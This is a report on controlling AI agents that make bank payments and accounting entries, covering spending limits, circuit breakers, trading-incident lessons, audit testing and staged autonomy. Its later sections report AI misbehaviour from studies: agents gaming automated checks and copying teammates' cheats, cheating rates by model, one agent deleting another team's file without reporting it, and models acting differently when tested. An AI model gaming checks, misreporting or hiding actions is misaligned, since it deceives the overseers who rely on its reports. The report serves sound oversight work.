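A cumulative limit can fail when agents work in parallel. Suppose $10,000 remains under the fleet limit and two agents each request $9,000 at the same moment. If the gate reads the counter for both requests before updating it for either, it approves both payments and $18,000 goes out.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this fault with agents that spent money on computing. Agents sharing an unprotected counter overspent in all 30 runs. Three safer designs were each tested in 30 runs, and the agents never overspent. One of these designs was an ordinary counter with a lock, which makes requests take turns.

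The gate should therefore check the limit and reserve the amount in one step that no other request can interrupt. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces this idea to a 1986 database technique called the escrow method. The reserved amount counts against the limit immediately. It becomes a permanent debit when the payment goes out, and the gate releases it only if the payment definitely did not go out.

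If the connection drops and it is unclear whether the money left, the gate should keep the reservation until the payment's status is confirmed. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, follows the same principle by charging an operation with an unclear outcome at its maximum when no better measurement exists. Reserving too much ties up part of the limit unnecessarily. Khan's software had to estimate the price of each call to a language model, and by default it reserved four to six times the actual cost. A bank usually knows the exact amount of a payment, so it can avoid most of that excess.

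When an agent hands work to other agents, their limits should come out of its own. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, does this by subtracting the second agent's budget from the first one's. An early version accepted negative budgets, so handing one over increased the first agent's budget. A bank could introduce a similar fault by counting refunds as negative payments, since a $9,000 refund would then let the agent pay out another $9,000 without review.

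### An hour with two agents

Suppose two agents may each send payments of up to $10,000 without approval. The payee limit is $25,000 in any 24 hours, and the fleet limit is $40,000 in any hour. Both totals in the table include the requested payment.

| Time | Request | Fleet total | Payee total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent A: $9,800 to a contractor | $9,800 | $9,800 | Sent |
| 10:05 | Agent B: $9,800 to the same contractor | $19,600 | $19,600 | Sent |
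| 10:06 | Agent A: $9,800 to the same contractor | $29,400 | $29,400 | Held by the payee limit |
| 10:10 | Agent A: $9,500 to a paper supplier | $29,100 | $9,500 | Sent |
| 10:20 | Agent A: $9,000 to an electrician | $38,100 | $9,000 | Sent |
| 10:20 | Agent B: $9,000 to a plumber | $47,100 | $9,000 | Held by the fleet limit |
| 11:01 | The plumber's payment again | $37,300 | $9,000 | Sent |

The two 10:20 requests arrive together. Without reservations, both would be checked against the $29,100 the agents had sent in the past hour, and both would go out. By 11:01 the first payment has dropped out of the window, which leaves enough room under the cap for the payment to the plumber.

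The plumber's payment can wait, but a checker should look at the contractor's, alongside the two that have already gone, because someone may have split an invoice for $29,400. The gate should send the contractor's payment to the checker rather than rely on the agent to do so. In a customer-service test in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), software blocked refunds that agents attempted before completing a required step in 20 runs, and the agents went on to complete the refund properly in only 14.

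The limits reduce the possible loss but do not eliminate it. The contractor received $19,600 before the gate held anything. A fleet limit of $40,000 an hour still allows $960,000 a day, so the bank also needs a daily limit.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stockbrokers faced this problem before banks did, because trading software has long sent orders faster than people can read them. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total. The broker must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with the wrong price or size, "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time". It must control these financial limits itself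 and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

Knight Capital, a large US broker, broke the rule on August 1, 2012. Its software split each customer order into smaller ones and used a counter to stop once the customer's order was complete. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had disabled the counter in some obsolete code years earlier and hadn't retested that code. A technician then missed one of eight servers during an update, and new orders triggered the obsolete code on that server. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

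The average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on order size wouldn't have helped. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. At their average rate of growth, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it showed no limits, gave no alerts and lagged behind the trading.

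Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect, so its technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the obsolete code on those as well. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The SEC also criticized Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A bank's gate could similarly compare the total it has sent with the total of the invoices due.

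### Citigroup's basket order

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that the system allowed traders to override. Hard blocks, which traders couldn't override, stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which showed the remaining total of about $196 billion.

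The software sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

The hard block on value was $2 billion for each company's shares, so a basket of 349 companies could total up to $698 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the basket's total since 2013, but London had none. Citigroup later added one at $4 billion, still about 69 times what the trader meant to sell.

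A warning was in place in London for baskets above $100 million, but it showed no figure because market data was missing. The missing data also made the field the trader checked show minus 58 million, which was close enough to the expected number to look right. A payment gate that can't calculate a total should hold the payment, because a warning without a number is easy to dismiss.

Automatic controls did far more than the people monitoring the trades. Software suspended orders worth $163 billion while the basket was selling. The team covering for absent colleagues didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and a second team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. But one automatic control had become too loose because Citigroup had raised its trigger from a 5% price move to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since. A bank that raises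 an agent's cap for a busy month should set the increase to expire. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, criticizes firms that don't make sure temporary increases revert.

### Setting the trigger

A velocity cap holds particular payments and lets the others continue, whereas a circuit breaker stops the agent when a change in the overall pattern suggests that something has gone wrong with it. If the bank or network starts rejecting more payments, the agent may be using bad account data. If checkers reject more payments, the agent may have begun to misread invoices. A rising share of payments to new accounts could mean that a thief is redirecting money, and unusual total outflow could come from duplicate payments or an agent stuck in a loop.

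The trigger has to allow for ordinary variation. Suppose an agent sends 250 payments an hour, of which 2%, or five, normally go to new accounts. If payments to new accounts occur at random, their hourly count can be modelled with a Poisson distribution, which gives the false-alarm rate over an eight-hour day for a breaker that checks once an hour. The last column assumes that a thief adds ten payments to new accounts within one hour.

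| Payments to new accounts that trip the breaker | Average time between false alarms | Chance of tripping in the thief's first hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 working days | 100% |
| 12 | 23 working days | 96% |
| 15 | More than 2 years | 56% |

Twelve looks like the best trigger here, but real payments don't arrive at random. A company that approves 30 new suppliers on Monday could trip the breaker when it pays them on Tuesday. The bank should first test the trigger against several months of past payments, and perhaps set a higher trigger for month-end. If the trigger is a rate, such as the share of payments rejected, the bank should also require a minimum number of payments, since one rejection out of two is 50%. A patient thief who adds only two payments an hour would trip the breaker in only about 3% of hours, so the daily limits have to contain that loss.

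### Stopping and restarting

When the breaker trips, the agent's payments will be at different stages, and the gate has to treat each stage differently.

| Stage | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | Keeps the payment in the queue and sends nothing |
| Approved but not sent | Keeps the reservation and repeats every check after the restart |
| Sent, with no reply yet | Asks the network what happened and doesn't send the payment again |
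| Final | Lists the payment for staff, who may ask for the money back |

Wang notes that freezing an agent does not affect payments it has already signed. A stop also has to reach any agents that the first one started. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down the chain automatically, and that each of these agents have a time limit in case the signal fails. Vendors are starting to supply manual stops. Fiserv's agentOS, launched in May 2026 for running agents in banks, has kill switches, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

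Any employee who monitors the agent should be able to stop it alone, without having to prove that something is wrong. Restarting it should require two people, neither of whom configured the agent, and they should first write down the cause. Knight's experience is a strong argument for finding that cause while the system is disconnected. Since a diagnosis can be wrong, the agent could then run at a tenth of its normal limits for the first hour. FINRA similarly recommends that when an order trips an overridable limit, staff record why they released it and a supervisor review those reasons separately.

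### How payments differ from trades

A broker can usually reverse a mistaken trade at the market price, so it loses only part of the amount. Knight lost about 7% of its unwanted positions and Citigroup about 3% of what it sold. A bank that pays a thief can lose everything it sent. A bank that can tolerate the same loss as a broker may therefore have to set its cap on unapproved payments at one-fifteenth or one-thirtieth of the broker's cap on trades.

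A low cap also does less damage in payments than in share trading. Share prices move within seconds, so a trade held for an hour may go through at a different price, while most suppliers won't notice a payment that arrives an hour late. Payments have no market price to check against, but most have an invoice or a payroll entry, which gives the bank a more exact figure. The market access rule covers brokers, so it doesn't require these controls for a bank's supplier payments.

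### When a halt does harm

If a breaker trips at 4 p.m. on payday, a company's staff may miss their rent, and the halt could cost them more than the error would have cost the company. An attacker can also trip the breaker deliberately to stop payments, for example by sending enough bad invoices to raise the rejection rate. If the same agent places protective holds on accounts, halting it completely would help a thief who is emptying one, so the breaker should block outgoing money but still allow those holds.

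The bank can reduce the harm by slowing the agent down before stopping it. At 70% of the hourly limit, the gate could alert an employee. At 90%, it could hold every payment to a new account and every payment above $2,000. At the limit, it could send only payments that people had approved in advance, such as wages. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest adding delays, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers when human reviewers fall behind. But a large enough jump in outflow should skip these stages and stop the agent immediately, because slowing down is the wrong response to a fault like Knight's.

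When a circuit breaker stops an agent completely, staff have to prepare payments by hand. If each clerk can prepare 60 payments a day, replacing an agent that prepares 2,000 a day would take about 33 clerks, and few companies will have kept that many. Staff can realistically cover only urgent payments, so the company needs an up-to-date list of them that staff can reach without the agent. It should also rehearse the switch to manual processing. Manual payments still need a maker, a checker and a cap, because a thief might trip the breaker to get a payment into a rushed queue.

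## Testing these controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the management of a listed bank to assess the bank's internal control over financial reporting each year and publish its conclusion. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. A company's filer status determines whether it needs that opinion, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed simplifying this classification, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026).

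The Act concerns a bank's financial reports, so it covers only some of an agent's actions. It usually covers payment approvals, because unauthorized payments can add up to an amount that distorts those reports. It doesn't cover emailing a customer's statements to a stranger, even though that action belongs in the top approval tier.

Auditors follow *AS 2201* (2007), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. Amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026 change one paragraph on planning and add another at the end, but they do not change the paragraphs on testing. The standard has no special rules for AI.

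### Key controls and how they fail

A journal entry records a change to the balances in a bank's ledger, such as the addition of $240,000 owed for legal work that has been done but not yet billed. Suppose the bank requires a second employee to review every entry above $50,000. If the bank relies on this review to prevent or detect a material misstatement (an error large enough to matter to investors), the review is a key control.

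The auditor tests a key control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. The design is effective if the review would stop the errors it is meant to stop when competent people with enough authority carry it out as written. It might not if staff could avoid the review by splitting a $90,000 entry in two. The control operates effectively if people actually carried it out that way. A failure of either kind is a deficiency. A deficiency becomes a material weakness when it leaves a reasonable possibility that the bank won't prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. The auditor must issue an adverse opinion if there is even one material weakness.

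A control can be deficient even if the accounts are correct. Citigroup reversed its mistaken $81 trillion credit, but an auditor would still want to know whether the check that caught it would have caught an $80 million error.

### Testing people and testing software

Because people's work varies, an auditor tests a manual control by sampling instances from across the year and looking for exceptions, which are cases where the control didn't operate as designed. For a review that happens many times a day, auditors commonly sample 25 to 60 instances.

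A clean sample of 25 proves less than it seems to. If reviewers fail to do the review properly a share *p* of the time, the chance of finding no exceptions is (1 − p)^25. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 11.3%

| Instances tested | Highest plausible failure rate, no exceptions | Highest plausible failure rate, one exception |
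|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Auditors can tolerate an 11% failure rate in reviews partly because a failed review does harm only when the entry is wrong. If 1% of entries are wrong and errors are independent of failed reviews, only about 0.1% of entries are both wrong and poorly reviewed. The two may not be independent at month-end, when both the clerk and the reviewer are in a hurry. Auditors also test the account balances directly.

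A conventional automated control needs far less testing. To test a rule that holds payments above $10,000 for a checker, the auditor can submit one payment just above the limit and see whether the system holds it. The program will treat the next one the same way unless someone changes the program, so the auditor also examines who can change it and how the bank approves changes. The PCAOB lets the auditor skip the payment test in later years if the bank shows no change to the rule and its controls over program changes still work. This approach is called benchmarking.

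Benchmarking can fail if the data changes while the program stays the same. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for positive amounts only, which stops working when staff begin to post credits.

### Why an agent fits neither method

Testing an agent once is not enough, even though it is software, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. An agent that handles a certain kind of entry correctly 98% of the time will almost certainly pass a single test, but it will get about 100 of 5,000 such entries wrong in a year.

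The vendor may also change the model. A bank can often keep using one version, but only until the vendor retires it. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* argues that the usual controls over access and program changes still apply to AI, but must extend to the model, the data fed into it and the software that directs it. The bank can't see all of these. In such cases, companies normally rely on a SOC 1 report, in which an outside auditor examines the vendor's controls, but KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not address agent-specific risks.

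Sampling the agent's work as if it were an employee's is better, but it can miss errors that affect few entries. If the agent misreads the invoices of one supplier, which account for 2% of entries, a random sample of 25 has a 60% chance of including none of them. A stratified sample would reduce this risk.

A model change also splits the auditor's sample. If the bank switches models in September, and 15 of the 25 items come from before the switch, only ten concern the new model. Finding no exceptions in those ten is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The new model matters most because the auditor's opinion describes the controls at year-end. A control must run long enough before that date for the auditor to test it, so a bank with a December year-end would be wise not to change models after September.

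### When the bank relies on the agent

The amount of testing depends on whether the bank relies on the agent's output. COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing bodies, publishes the main US framework for judging internal control. Under COSO's February guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026), management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as part of the evidence that a control works. For example, the bank is relying on an AI system if the system matches journal entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves the entries from its output alone. The bank isn't relying on the system if an employee redoes the matching, for every entry or for a sample, and documents the review.

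A bank that relies on the agent needs to keep the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. If the bank doesn't rely on the agent, it may need less evidence about the agent but has to pay for an employee's time.

### The agent performs a reconciliation

In a reconciliation, someone compares two records of the same money and explains any difference. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) describes a bot that compares a company's bank statement with its ledger and sends the reconciliation to an accountant only if the difference exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the bot performs the control alone. Because the bot follows fixed rules, the auditor can test it like other software. An agent that decides whether "DUPONT NETT OCT" on a statement refers to an invoice from Dupont Nettoyage needs more testing.

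The evidence that the control operated is the original statement, the ledger balance, the agent's list of matches, the items it couldn't match and a record of how staff resolved them. An auditor can use these records to redo the reconciliation. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, changes to AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, require auditors to understand how a company received and processed electronic information from outside, and to test either the information or the controls over it (PCAOB, 2025). An agent that downloads the statement is part of that process, so the bank should have separate software fetch the file and store a copy that the agent can't alter.

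A control's precision is the size of error it would reliably catch. If the agent may write off differences of up to $500 a day in each of 40 accounts, it could write off $20,000 a day, or $5 million over 250 working days. KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a manager's review of expenses, where a quarterly review has to catch errors a quarter the size of those an annual review would catch, because four small errors can add up to a large one.

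An exception is a wrong match, a skipped account or a write-off above the limit. A difference that the agent correctly sends to an employee is an exception only if nobody resolves it.

The bank can make the agent much easier to test by limiting it to proposing matches. A fixed program then checks that the amounts agree, that no item appears twice and that the total equals the statement. The auditor can test the program once and sample only the matches that need judgment. KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026) reports that early adopters are taking a related approach, using AI to write code that gives the same result every time.

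### The agent reviews a person's journal entry

If an accountant enters the $240,000 for legal work and an agent approves it, the bank will probably have a harder time defending the control. AS 2201 requires auditors to determine whether "the person performing the control" has the necessary authority and competence, but it is unclear how they should judge an agent. KPMG's 2025 handbook gives the example of a junior accountant who reviews a supervisor's entries and can't realistically challenge them. An agent has enough authority only if the ledger software refuses any entry the agent rejects, and if the people who post entries can't override the agent or change its instructions. Emett likewise recommends separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its output.

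To show that the agent is competent, the bank can test it on entries the bank knows are wrong. Suppose the agent rejects all 60 test entries that are wrong by $100,000 or more, but only 41 of the 60 that are wrong by $10,000. The bank could then claim a precision of about $100,000, though the agent could plausibly still miss up to 4.9% of errors that size or larger. If another agent had prepared the entries, the bank would also have to show that the two don't tend to miss the same errors.

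Evidence of the review would include the documents the agent opened, its answer to each question it had to check, and the model version. Approving an unsupported entry is an exception, and so is approving any entry without opening the documents. An agent that rejects a bad entry nine times and approves it the tenth is harder to classify, but it would be safer to treat that as a failure, since the real entry gets only one review.

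Emett suggests that control failures in such systems may need to be defined by acceptable ranges for several measures rather than a simple pass or fail. This change is smaller than it sounds, because an effective control can already have some exceptions under AS 2201. Setting the range as a percentage of entries is risky, because an agent that is 98% accurate could still approve the year's largest misstatement.

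KPMG's 2026 report on governance finds that finance executives largely keep AI out of journal entry processing for now, and that most see an AI system that performs controls alone as a challenge for current audit frameworks.

### A person reviews the agent's journal entry

According to Uniqus Consultech's *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), agents already prepare accruals, which are entries for costs a company has incurred but not yet been billed for. KPMG's 2024 guide treats a person's review of such an entry as a manual control, much like a manager checking a colleague's work. The auditor can therefore sample these reviews in the usual way.

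The evidence is the entry as the agent submitted it, the documents the reviewer used, and any questions or corrections. The control's precision depends on which differences the reviewer investigates. If the reviewer investigates only accruals that differ from the supplier's estimate by more than $10,000, the review may miss smaller errors. An entry is an exception if it posts before the review, if the reviewer approves an amount that contradicts the contract, or if the reviewer looks only at the agent's summary. In the last case, the bank is relying on the agent, so it has to test the agent too.

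Reviewing entries can't reveal an entry that the agent never made. In one of Emett's examples, a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, and an AI system that based accruals on past invoices stopped recording the monthly cost. The accounting team found the gap only when it compared the month's expenses with what it had expected. The bank therefore needs a list of expected accruals that the agent doesn't maintain.

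The bank may also show people only the unusual entries. *AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026) suggests this for accounts payable accruals, while keeping individual approval for manual journal entries and fair value estimates. This approach saves a great deal of time, but if the agent decides which entries are unusual, the auditor has to test that decision too. A sample drawn only from the entries people reviewed would miss the agent's worst mistakes, which are the unusual entries it failed to flag.

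### Why "approved" doesn't prove review

A log entry that reads "Approved, M. Ortiz, 4:52 p.m." shows that someone using Ortiz's login clicked the approval button. It doesn't show whether Ortiz spent ten minutes on the contract or cleared 40 entries in two minutes.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually provide, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and redoing the control. Reading the log counts as inspection, but the log is a very short document. Redoing the review provides stronger evidence, but if the entry is correct, the auditor still can't tell whether Ortiz read anything before approving it, because approval was the right decision either way. AS 2201 similarly bars auditors from inferring that a control works just because they found no misstatements in the accounts.

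Signs of actual work are more persuasive, such as a question to the law firm, an entry sent back with a reason, or a note explaining why a $30,000 difference was acceptable. KPMG's 2025 handbook advises reviewers to record their reasoning as they go. If the bank plants errors, the share Ortiz catches is even better evidence.

Written reasons are weaker evidence once an AI system can produce them. An agent can write "compared with the engagement letter" without opening the letter, and a busy reviewer can ask an assistant to draft the same sentence. The bank therefore also needs its separate log of which documents the agent or reviewer opened. Many companies are not ready for this. In Corporate Board Member's spring 2026 survey, *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI*, 26% of audit partners cited poor documentation of AI models, assumptions and decision logic.

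### Whether automated tests can replace sampling

A bank could also test the agent every night on thousands of cases with known answers. Accountants disagree about whether this could replace sampling the agent's real work.

If the agent passes 3,000 independent test cases without an error, its highest plausible error rate on such cases is 0.1%, compared with 11.3% for an error-free sample of 25. The bank can also include rare errors that a random sample would seldom contain, and repeat the whole test within hours of a model change. KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025) reports that Alphabet's controller, Amie Thuener, listed such tests among five ways to control AI during a conference panel. KPMG expects companies to shift gradually from human review to more automated controls. At the same conference, Anita Doutt of the SEC's accounting staff said that AI models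 need continuous monitoring rather than periodic checks.

Others are more cautious. Elggren and colleagues write that human review remains the standard for most current uses that could affect estimates, disclosures or other high-risk areas. They expect auditors to look for evidence, beyond the initial tests, that management found and corrected problems throughout the reporting period. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) also favors continuous monitoring, but calls for appropriate human oversight wherever AI output could affect material amounts.

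AS 2201 doesn't clearly settle the question. It requires auditors to test a control directly, and a nightly test does run the actual agent. But the 0.1% applies only to invoices like those in the test. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout in October, the agent could pass every night and still misread that supplier's real invoices for the rest of the year. The test also can't show that the agent was switched on, received every entry or had its rejections enforced.

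Automated tests seem able to replace some sampling, but not all of it. They are better than sampling for checking whether a new model still recognizes known errors. The bank still needs to sample real entries to check whether the control operated and whether the test cases resemble its current work. The daily quality sample it already takes could supply much of this evidence if staff keep the documents and a record of their conclusions.

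An auditor may use other people's work only if those people are competent and objective, so the auditor will rely very little on a test written by the agent's developers. Internal auditors could write the test cases instead, keep them from the developers and replace some each month. Deloitte advises companies to agree early with their auditors on what evidence will be sufficient. For a nightly test, the bank should reach that agreement before the year begins, because it can't go back and run tests it missed.

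## Relaxing approval as an agent's record grows

If checkers have found almost nothing wrong with an agent's payments for months, a bank will reasonably ask why it still pays them to approve those payments. It could let some go through without prior approval and review a sample afterwards. Whether the agent's record justifies this depends on how carefully the checkers reviewed the payments and how much a single mistake could cost.

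### The autonomy ladder

Banks usually hand over authority to an agent in four stages. In the first, called shadow mode, the agent prepares a payment that nobody uses, and the bank compares it with the one a clerk prepared. Next, the agent proposes payments and a clerk decides whether to enter them. In the third stage, the agent submits payments itself and a checker approves each one. Finally, payments go out without approval and an employee reviews a sample later.

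The table suggests what a bank could require at each stage of paying supplier invoices.

| Stage | What the bank should show before moving on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | The agent's payments match the clerks' on 1,000 invoices, and someone has explained every difference | The accounts payable manager |
| Propose | Clerks rarely correct the proposals, and the gate blocks unapproved payments in tests | The manager and the risk team |
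| Act with approval | The error rate is low enough, the bank can tolerate the largest possible loss, and checkers catch most planted errors | A risk committee |
| Act with sampling | The earlier evidence still holds | The risk committee, at fixed dates |

The committee's members shouldn't include the agent's developers or the manager whose budget pays for the checkers.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes similar levels for agents that repair computer networks. An agent moves up only after it performs well on every measure for a minimum period. At the top level, the agent can refine its own procedures. A bank should avoid allowing this because every refinement would make the earlier evidence about the agent less relevant.

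The bank should relax approval separately for each type of action. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) widens an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of action, and doesn't count evidence from one class towards another. Ten thousand correct fee refunds are little evidence that an agent can safely change a supplier's account number. IMDA also recommends a gradual rollout that starts with trained users, restricted tools and low-risk systems.

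### What a clean record proves

If an agent has made no errors in *n* independent actions, the highest plausible error rate *p*, at 95% confidence, satisfies the same equation as a clean audit sample:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so:

n × p ≈ 3, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

To show that fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 is wrong, a bank needs about 30,000 payments that people checked properly and found correct. Checking them at three minutes each takes 1,500 hours. An agent that prepares 2,000 payments a day produces enough in three weeks, but one that freezes 40 accounts a day would need three years to reach the same number.

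Each error lengthens the record the bank needs.

| Errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Actions needed to show fewer than 1 error in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 105,000 |

An agent has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that errs once in 30,000 payments, three times better than required, would complete 30,000 without an error only 37% of the time. The bank should still count every error since it last changed the agent. If it restarted the count after each error, an agent that errs once in 10,000 payments would eventually complete 30,000 in a row without an error by luck, on average after about 190,000 payments and 19 errors.

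The bank can judge each action against its break-even error rate, above which approval is worth its cost, rather than hold every action to one error in 10,000. For a $200 loss, that rate was 2.5%, so about 120 error-free payments would show that the agent is below it. For an $18,400 loss, it was about 1 in 3,700, so the agent needs about 11,000 error-free payments.

### When the average looks good

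Suppose an agent prepares 600 supplier payments a day. Over 50 working days, checkers approve 30,000 payments at a cost of $105,000. A careful recheck of all of them finds that the agent made six errors, each of which would have cost the bank $200. Approval therefore prevented at most $1,200 in losses, so the case for promoting the agent looks very strong.

But suppose 1 payment in 100,000 would send $900,000 to a thief. There is a 74% chance that the agent's record of 30,000 payments includes none of these. The agent prepares 150,000 payments a year, of which 1.5 on average would go to a thief. A checker who catches 70% of these prevents an average of $945,000 in losses a year, while approving every payment costs $525,000. Promoting the agent would therefore cost the bank about $420,000 a year on average.

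Waiting for a longer record wouldn't help much. Approval breaks even when about 1 payment in 180,000 causes the large loss, and showing that the true rate is lower would take 540,000 payments without such a loss, or more than three and a half years.

The bank would do better to split the action type by payment size. If 5% of the payments are above $50,000, it can keep approving those 7,500 a year for about $26,000, let the rest run without approval, and review a sample of them. This saves nearly $500,000 a year in approval costs, and the bank can lose no more than $50,000 on any single unapproved payment. It also needs cumulative limits to stop anyone from splitting a large payment to avoid approval.

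User reports also suggest that most agent errors are minor and a few are very serious. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. People probably report dramatic incidents more often than dull ones, so the true share of severe incidents may be lower. Even at 3.4%, a record with 20 errors would have about an even chance of containing no severe ones.

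### Why the record may mislead

A record includes only the errors that somebody noticed. If checkers catch a share *c* of errors, a record of *n* payments with no detected errors supports an upper bound on the error rate of about 3 / (*c* × *n*). At a catch rate of 70%, the bank needs about 43,000 payments instead of 30,000 to support a bound of 1 in 10,000. If the checkers approve everything without reading it, no number of payments is enough. The bank can estimate the catch rate by planting errors and counting how many the checkers catch.

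*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* uses the rate at which people override an agent to help decide whether to promote it to greater autonomy, so an agent could earn promotion because its checkers rubber-stamp its actions.

Most records also consist mainly of easy cases. Suppose 29,400 of the 30,000 payments are routine monthly invoices and 600 are unusual, such as bills for half-finished work. The record supports an error rate below 1 in 10,000 overall, but only below 1 in 200 for the unusual payments. The bank could relax approval for the routine payments and keep requiring it for the unusual ones.

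Even the routine payments may provide less evidence than their number suggests. If each of 300 suppliers sends about 100 invoices in its own unchanging layout, and the agent's errors come from misreading layouts, the record is closer to 300 independent tests than to 30,000. The highest plausible error rate is then about 1%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends testing agents repeatedly because the databases, data formats and tools around them change. Relaxing approval can itself raise the fraud rate by attracting thieves to payments that nobody checks. The bank can't measure the new rate beforehand, but it can limit the damage by starting with a low daily limit on the total value of payments made without approval.

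An agent that behaves well alone may not do so among other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating on an automated check spreads, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied cheats labelled as rejected. A bank should therefore require new evidence when it gives an agent access to other agents' work. If it demotes an agent for cheating, it should also check any others that saw the cheating.

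A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, so good test results don't guarantee good behavior in live work.

### Changing the model

A new model version largely resets the evidence because the existing record describes the old version. The security firm Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows how much models can differ. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

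Models from the same developer also differ widely in their tendency to cheat. Faisal reports 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6%. A bank whose agent earned its record on Neon could more than double the agent's tendency to cheat by switching it to Hydrogen.

These percentages don't predict payment errors, since an agent that never cheats can still misread an invoice. They are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The ranking also changes with the type of failure. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting planted instructions, so a low cheating rate isn't evidence of security against forged invoices. The large differences between models are still a strong reason not to transfer one model's record to another.

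The bank can rebuild some of the evidence within days by running the new model in shadow mode on stored invoices. This would show whether the new model repeats the old one's successes, but the stored invoices won't include new types of fraud. Live payments should therefore return to full approval while the new model builds its own record.

IMDA suggests grading changes by risk, from light review for minor prompt refinements to immediate reassessment for critical changes. A bank should classify very few changes as minor, because one new sentence in a prompt can alter how the agent treats every invoice.

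### How users' trust grows

People tend to give an agent more freedom as they get used to it, whether or not they have measured its error rate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

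Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That interpretation is plausible for programmers, but watching and intervening would work badly for instant payments, which are final before anyone can interrupt.

Some of this trust may be justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, where people can undo most mistakes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a separate sample of customers' use of its models. The people who reached 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

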